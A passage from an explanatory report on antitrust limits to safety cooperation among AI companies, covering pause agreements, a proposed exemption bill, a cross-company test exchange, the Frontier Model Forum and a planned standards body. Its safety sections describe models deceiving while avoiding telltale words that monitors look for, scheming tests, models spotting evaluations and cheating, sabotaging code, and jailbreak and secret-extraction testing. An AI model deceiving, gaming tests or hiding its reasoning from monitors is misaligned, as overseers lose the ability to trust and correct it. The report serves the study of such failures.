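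The subscribers are better placed than the cities in the smog suits on one point, because they are customers. A customer who pays the same price for a product that improves less has suffered the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent, so the AI companies can take little reassurance from the 1973 dismissals.

Government help looks unlikely. President Trump rejected Amodei's call on social media and blamed a "conspiracy" for efforts to limit AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to collude. In November Trump conceded to foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but still opposed robust regulation, as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

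The administration is friendlier to cooperation aimed at China. In April it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation of American models, as Just Security notes. Sharing signs of a distillation campaign protects the companies' lead, while slowing down might reduce it.

In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered a question about a special antitrust exemption opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from the agencies. Guidance would reassure companies about the agencies' own plans, but it would not bind state attorneys general or subscribers, and subscribers were the ones who sued.

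### Why the research statute does not help

The NCRPA protects companies that do research together, but a pause is an agreement not to do some research. The Act excludes agreements on how members market their products, which would include an agreed release date. It also excludes agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect the venture's secrets or results. A consortium could therefore get the Act's protection for a joint project on evaluations by notifying the agencies, but an agreement among its members to stop training larger models would not be protected.

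Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $20 each. A notified research venture found liable for that loss would owe $200 million, plus interest and legal fees, while companies outside the Act would owe $600 million.

Outside the Act, the companies would have to argue about which legal test applies. If a court treated the pause as an output restriction, it would normally not consider the benefits. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that the legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. The article considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone finds a remedy.

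If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. If they sign a contract with each other to stop, the risk of per se treatment is high. If each contracts separately with an outside auditor who runs the tests and orders the pauses, their legal position is better, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A pause works better when companies commit to it, check on each other and punish cheating, but all of these also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

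Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had justified by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to plan for years of litigation, and few would risk treble damages on the chance of leniency.

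Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring. CAMP's members never needed such a law, because their agreements left each of them free to sell whatever it liked.

### What the Schiff-Banks bill would change

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill before Congress, would create the exemption that Amodei asked for and go further. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with two sponsors in the House.

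| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| 2, covered risks | Limits the bill to six dangers |
| 2, exclusive purpose | Requires that no more than an insubstantial part of the companies' action serve any other purpose |
| 3(a)(1) | Lets companies share information, software, data and staff to deal with a covered risk |
| 3(a)(2) | Lets companies jointly delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, if they first give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction |
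| 3(b) | Protects a company that receives help only if it uses the help for security and has reasonable internal controls against other uses |
| 3(c) | Makes the companies prove good faith and exclusive purpose |
| 3(d) | Keeps price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information out of the protection for sharing; preserves private suits over conduct the bill does not exempt |
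| 3(e) | Keeps the notices secret |
| 4 | Lets the Attorney General seek an injunction, even against companies that meet the test, if their action would probably increase AI security risks overall |

The six dangers are theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea; help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of human control over an AI system; AI that improves itself in a way that could cause one of these; and unauthorized access to models. Amodei's worries clearly fall within this list. Fraud, bad medical advice and harm to children are mostly outside it, so a consortium that worked on those would still depend on the NCRPA.

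Clause 3(a)(2) is the important one because it covers joint delay, which courts are the most likely to condemn without considering its merits. Lawyers could already defend much of the sharing in clause 3(a)(1). The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they started, but they would not need its permission or have to wait for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

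Just Security suggests a modest use for this power. A recent executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. Several companies might be willing to give the government 90 days if their rivals did the same, and the bill would let them make that agreement.

The protection is weaker than it looks because it is an affirmative defense. A company can still be sued and has to prove its case, probably after handing over many internal documents. The requirement of exclusive purpose makes this harder, because a pause also saves the companies money on training and lets them earn more from their existing models. A plaintiff would argue that they paused for those benefits. Joint work on a dual-use technique, such as training on human feedback, would face the same argument.

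The ban on price fixing and market division in clause 3(d) applies only to sharing under clause 3(a)(1). The drafters may have thought the exclusive-purpose rule was enough to prevent these abuses during a joint delay, but it would have been more cautious to repeat the ban there.

The bill would not shield the companies from the subscribers' suit, because it protects only delays that companies have reported in advance. Like the FRONTIER Act, it has to pass before this Congress ends. Just Security's contributors, whose institute advised the sponsors, think the safeguards would make abuse highly unlikely. Because the notices would be secret, that would be difficult for anyone outside the Justice Department to check.

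### Delaying the remedy or the hazard

Supporters of a slowdown can say that the smog case is a poor comparison. The carmakers allegedly held back a valve that reduced pollution, and each year of delay put millions more dirty cars on the road, whereas AI companies would be holding back the technology that might do the damage. Their agreement would be more like rival carmakers agreeing not to sell a faster car until somebody had built brakes for it.

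The burden of delay also falls on different people. Delaying pollution controls saved carmakers and their customers money while everyone else breathed dirtier air. A pause in AI development would deny AI companies new products and their customers better ones, while making other people safer. Companies that propose to give up sales deserve some benefit of the doubt about their motives.

AI companies don't deserve unlimited trust, because a pause can be profitable. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and the leading company would keep its lead if everybody stopped at once. A rival about to overtake it would lose the most. Felstead quotes Anthropic's remark that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is."

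Hazard and remedy are also harder to separate in AI than they were with a crankcase valve. A model that can break into computers can also find the flaws that defenders need to fix. AI agents have already reduced measurable alignment failures in small models, and more capable agents might do so in larger ones. A pause in capabilities could therefore also slow safety research. Because developers train much of a model's safety into the same weights as its skills, a postponed model may be both more dangerous and better behaved than the one people are using now.

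Outsiders would have trouble judging which effect was larger, since the companies would hold most of the evidence. California's officials had the same difficulty in 1964, and they learned that exhaust controls were feasible for 1966 cars because four companies outside the agreement had built some. In AI, the developers outside a pause would probably be several months behind, and they could not easily show that the leaders' unreleased safeguards were ready. A company that wanted more time could keep reporting that its safeguards were not ready.

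The 1982 order suggests terms that would make the difference easier to see. Each company would stay free to release any filter, monitor or evaluation as soon as it was ready, whatever the companies had agreed about models. Each could also tell regulators, without the others' consent, that it thought the pause was no longer necessary. A pause that followed a failed test, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, would be easier to defend than a general promise to go slower, because the companies could point to a particular danger and the test result that would end the pause.

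This would depend on evaluations that are still unreliable, and an outside body would need access to the models to confirm the results. The bill's sponsors could easily improve it by setting an end date for every delay and requiring each notice to be published once the danger had passed. If the danger had not passed by that date, the companies would have to come back and explain why.

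## What AI companies already do together

Rival AI companies have already cooperated on safety by testing each other's models, exchanging warnings about attacks and paying for outside research. If the comparison with carmakers is sound, they should cooperate most on work that resembles crash testing, and little or not at all on work that resembles developing software for driverless cars.

### The test exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

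In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models, and both published the results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

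The table gives the main results from OpenAI's half, which OpenAI (2025) described in detail.

| What OpenAI tested | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | The model's instructions contained a password, and simulated users tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | The reasoning models of both companies mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
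| Not making things up | Questions about real people and obscure facts, without web access | The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent; OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more, both rightly and wrongly |
| Not scheming | 13 situations that tempted the model to break a rule or lie, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the companies |

The jailbreak results depended heavily on the grader, which was an AI model. One question came from a landlord who despised families with babies and wanted a polite way to turn them down. Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader marked its answer a success. Opus 4 told the landlord to judge every applicant by the same financial criteria, as the law requires, and the grader marked its answer a failure. After reading a large sample of such cases, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude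 models and its own reasoning models.

The companies' products also differ in ways that complicate a common test. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message" that the Claude models have no equivalent for. In one test, which required the model to tutor math without giving away answers, adding this message raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75. OpenAI left the message out of the main comparison to keep it fair, so the results don't reflect a safeguard that customers can use.

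Another problem with the scheming tests was that OpenAI designed nearly all of the situations by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models. A score of zero in 100 runs also doesn't rule out occasional lying, because a model that lies in 1 percent of runs has about a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 without lying.

On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. More testing would not settle whether a model that often declines to answer is better than one that is more often wrong, because that depends on what the user needs. The fight over the federal braking standard was the same kind of disagreement.

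Anthropic's half of the exchange tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing and help with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than expected to comply with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, which makes the exchange more useful as an outside check than as a source of discoveries.

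The exchange was much looser than a CAMP project, because the companies did not write a test together. It was like two carmakers buying each other's cars and crashing them in their own laboratories. OpenAI said that more standardization would make the exchange easier to repeat and that government bodies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute were well placed to help.

The exchange also covered only public models, which anybody can test without permission. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company's researchers have since published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud, without needing an exchange agreement. Rivals would learn much more from testing each other's models before release, when the developer can still fix them.

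Felstead suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. That is plausible but a guess, and commercial rivalry explains the choice at least as well. In the month the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Both companies had already agreed to let the US government test unreleased models, so they were willing to show them to an outsider that was not a competitor. TechBriefly (2025) reported that researchers at both companies still hoped to test future models together.

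### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's nearest equivalent of CAMP is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading developers launched in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and ways to poison training data; threats, such as groups trying to break into a model; and worrying capabilities, such as signs that a model could help with weapons or act on its own. Only members receive the information. The Forum and the companies' lawyers spent about a year defining what members could share and setting up legal protections. The agreement came 20 months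 after the Forum's launch, and AI models can go through several generations in that time.

In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws. The Forum had also used it to develop guidance on how models should answer cyber and biology questions that have both good and bad uses, and datasets for testing the answers. That is the closest the AI companies have come to CAMP's usual product, a shared test method. But Felstead notes that the Forum has released very few details about how the sharing works, so outsiders cannot judge how much the companies tell each other.

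The Frontier Model Forum has also allocated more than $10 million for research through its partnership with the AI Safety Fund, partly for new evaluations such as the Virology Capability Test, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). That is about half the cost of CAMP's 2001 program, without adjusting for inflation, and the AI industry has far more to spend on research. Like the carmakers' battery consortium, the fund pays outsiders to do the work.

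The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has told Congress that the members hold back because of antitrust law. The written *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), for a House subcommittee hearing on June 4, asks for clear guidance on what security information companies may share, especially about distillation. Just Security quotes a stronger statement by Meserole, that the members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it ..."

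The lawyers' antitrust concerns have some basis, even though all the members face the same threat. Companies can help each other spot distillation by sharing account details, network addresses and hashes of suspicious prompts. But countering it could mean agreeing to turn away the same customers, which a court might see as a boycott, or to release new models only to trusted partners, which it might see as an output restriction. CAMP's work never required its members to agree on whom to sell cars to.

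### The joint paper on readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so a monitor can sometimes catch a model planning to deceive. In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organizations published a joint paper on how to preserve this ability, with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni as first authors. The researchers reasoned that a model working on a hard problem has to use the written text as scratch paper, so its real plans tend to show up there.

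They also explained how developers could lose this advantage by accident. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to a reader, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning that has little to do with its answer. If training rewards only correct results, the text may drift into shorthand that people can't follow. Future models might also do most of their reasoning in internal numbers without writing it down. The researchers asked developers to measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them before training or releasing a model.

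The test exchange gave an early example of why rivals should share what they learn about deception in their models. OpenAI found that o3 usually stated its plans to lie explicitly, although some of its reasoning contained strange phrases such as "overshadow illusions." Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception while deceiving. A monitor that works well on one company's models might therefore miss the same behavior in another's.

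The paper's advice was not binding. It would be more effective for every developer to promise to avoid models that reason without words, but they would also be agreeing to give up a technique that might turn out to be faster or cheaper. The German carmakers got into trouble for a similar agreement, though their motives were worse. A shared measure of readability would carry much less legal risk, because each company could decide for itself what to do with its score.

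### The talks of September 2026

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

The talks were at least partly about a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates US brokers and investment firms. Nearly all American brokerage firms must join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar in July, according to the Chinese financial news site JRJ (2026).

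The companies originally wanted the government to take part. The White House considered a joint public-private body and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first. These details come from Li (2026), a Chinese-language Wallstreetcn article summarizing reporting by The Information. By September 24 the companies were planning to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

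The planners' working name for the body was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices and decide who is qualified to audit them. The planners had not settled whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some of them thought had too few resources. They were considering Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, but had not yet contacted everyone on their list.

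SAFA would copy FINRA's structure without the federal law that makes FINRA effective. A brokerage firm that ignores FINRA can lose its right to do business, while an AI company that ignored SAFA would mostly risk bad publicity. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

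Leaving out smaller rivals also creates a legal risk, because they may sue if three leading companies write a standard they cannot meet. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. SAFA could reduce this risk by giving outsiders a vote, but that would make agreement harder.

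Observers disagree about how much antitrust law limits joint safety work. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the companies have more room for it than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Lehane's confidence is hard to reconcile with Meserole's caution, since OpenAI belongs to the Forum, but they may have been talking about different activities. Writing standards for outside testing carries fairly little antitrust risk, while coordinating against distillation may affect who can buy what.

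### Five kinds of safety research

The table rates five kinds of AI safety work on the features that helped carmakers cooperate. The ratings are rough summaries of the evidence, and every row has exceptions.

| Kind of work | Agreed test | Separable | Improves the product | Speed of spread | Available convener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluations | Partly; better for hacking than for honesty | Yes | Hardly | Fast, but tests soon go out of date | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute |
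| Incident and threat data | Often, since rivals can try a reported jailbreak themselves | Yes for threats; less so for full transcripts | Hardly for threats; transcripts can help train a rival's model | Must spread within days to be useful | Frontier Model Forum, for its six members |
| Separable safeguards, such as filters | Mostly | Yes, except probes | Seldom | Weeks once published | None dedicated; the Forum could do it |
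| Training methods | Only for failures that researchers can already measure | No | Often | Months | None |
| Study of model internals | Rarely | Tools partly; findings about one model, no | Little so far | Fast, because much of it is public | None dedicated |

Shared evaluations, threat data and separable safeguards resemble the carmakers' joint work. They reveal little about how a company builds its main product, and customers rarely choose a model because of them. Evaluations also have the best organizations to bring companies together. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the UK institute's methods for checking whether a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The weak point is agreement on the tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for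 danger can't keep up* (2026) that models are cheating more and learning to recognize when they are being evaluated.

Training methods are the least like the carmakers' work, because they change the whole model and often make it more attractive to customers. The study of model internals is closer because, like a crash dummy, it has little commercial value so far, but researchers seldom agree on how to tell whether an explanation of a model's behavior is right.

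The projects AI companies have chosen to work on together fit this pattern. The test exchange, the Forum's jailbreak collections and the fund's virology test are all similar in kind to the carmakers' joint work. No two frontier developers are publicly known to run a joint project on training methods.

AI companies cooperate less deeply on evaluations than expected. In 2025 each company still brought its own, although they should have built a common set by now if evaluations are so easy to share. This is probably partly because no public body gives AI companies the money and staff that NHTSA gave CAMP. The companies also share some information about their training methods, which they were expected to keep secret.

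### Training methods that companies publish anyway

AI companies publish some of their training methods for free, which is the hardest fact to fit into the comparison with automotive consortia. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is a recent example from Anthropic's public blog. It describes work at Anthropic in which AI agents reduced ten alignment failures. The agents proposed training data and methods that had to improve results on several safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

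Publishing them probably didn't hurt Anthropic much, because a method that preserves general ability wins few customers, even though it changes the weights. This suggests that commercial value predicts secrecy better than separability does, and that a consortium could work on training methods that make a model more honest without making it more useful.

Protecting a lead does not fully explain what companies choose to publish. OpenAI published its InstructGPT recipe in 2022, when its own tests already showed that customers strongly preferred the result. DeepSeek published an even more valuable recipe, for its reasoning model, in 2025. Companies also gain from publishing, such as by building a reputation that attracts researchers and outside developers who build on their models. A company that is behind also has less of a lead to protect. OpenAI, which was ahead, described its own reasoning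 method only in general terms.

Research may also move some training methods closer to the seat-belt end of the scale. In July 2026 Anthropic published a way of confining dual-use knowledge to particular modules inside a language model, which the developer can switch on or off. If this works in frontier models, a company could turn on the biology module for vetted biologists and leave it off for everyone else. Rivals could not exchange modules, since each would fit only one model, but they could compare tests of whether a model still reveals dangerous knowledge when the module is off.

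AI companies share much of their research on model internals without an outside organizer. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for studying the internals of its open-weight Gemma models. Academics and rival companies can use the tools on the same models and check each other's results, which partly makes up for the lack of an agreed test.

Publishing is also legally simpler than a consortium, because a company that publishes a method decides alone and has no agreement with a rival for a court to examine. But anyone can read the result, including people who want to misuse a model. The Frontier Model Forum says that some of the tools it hopes to share are too sensitive to release publicly. Working jailbreaks and tests for weapons skills belong in that category, so companies still need a private channel to share them.
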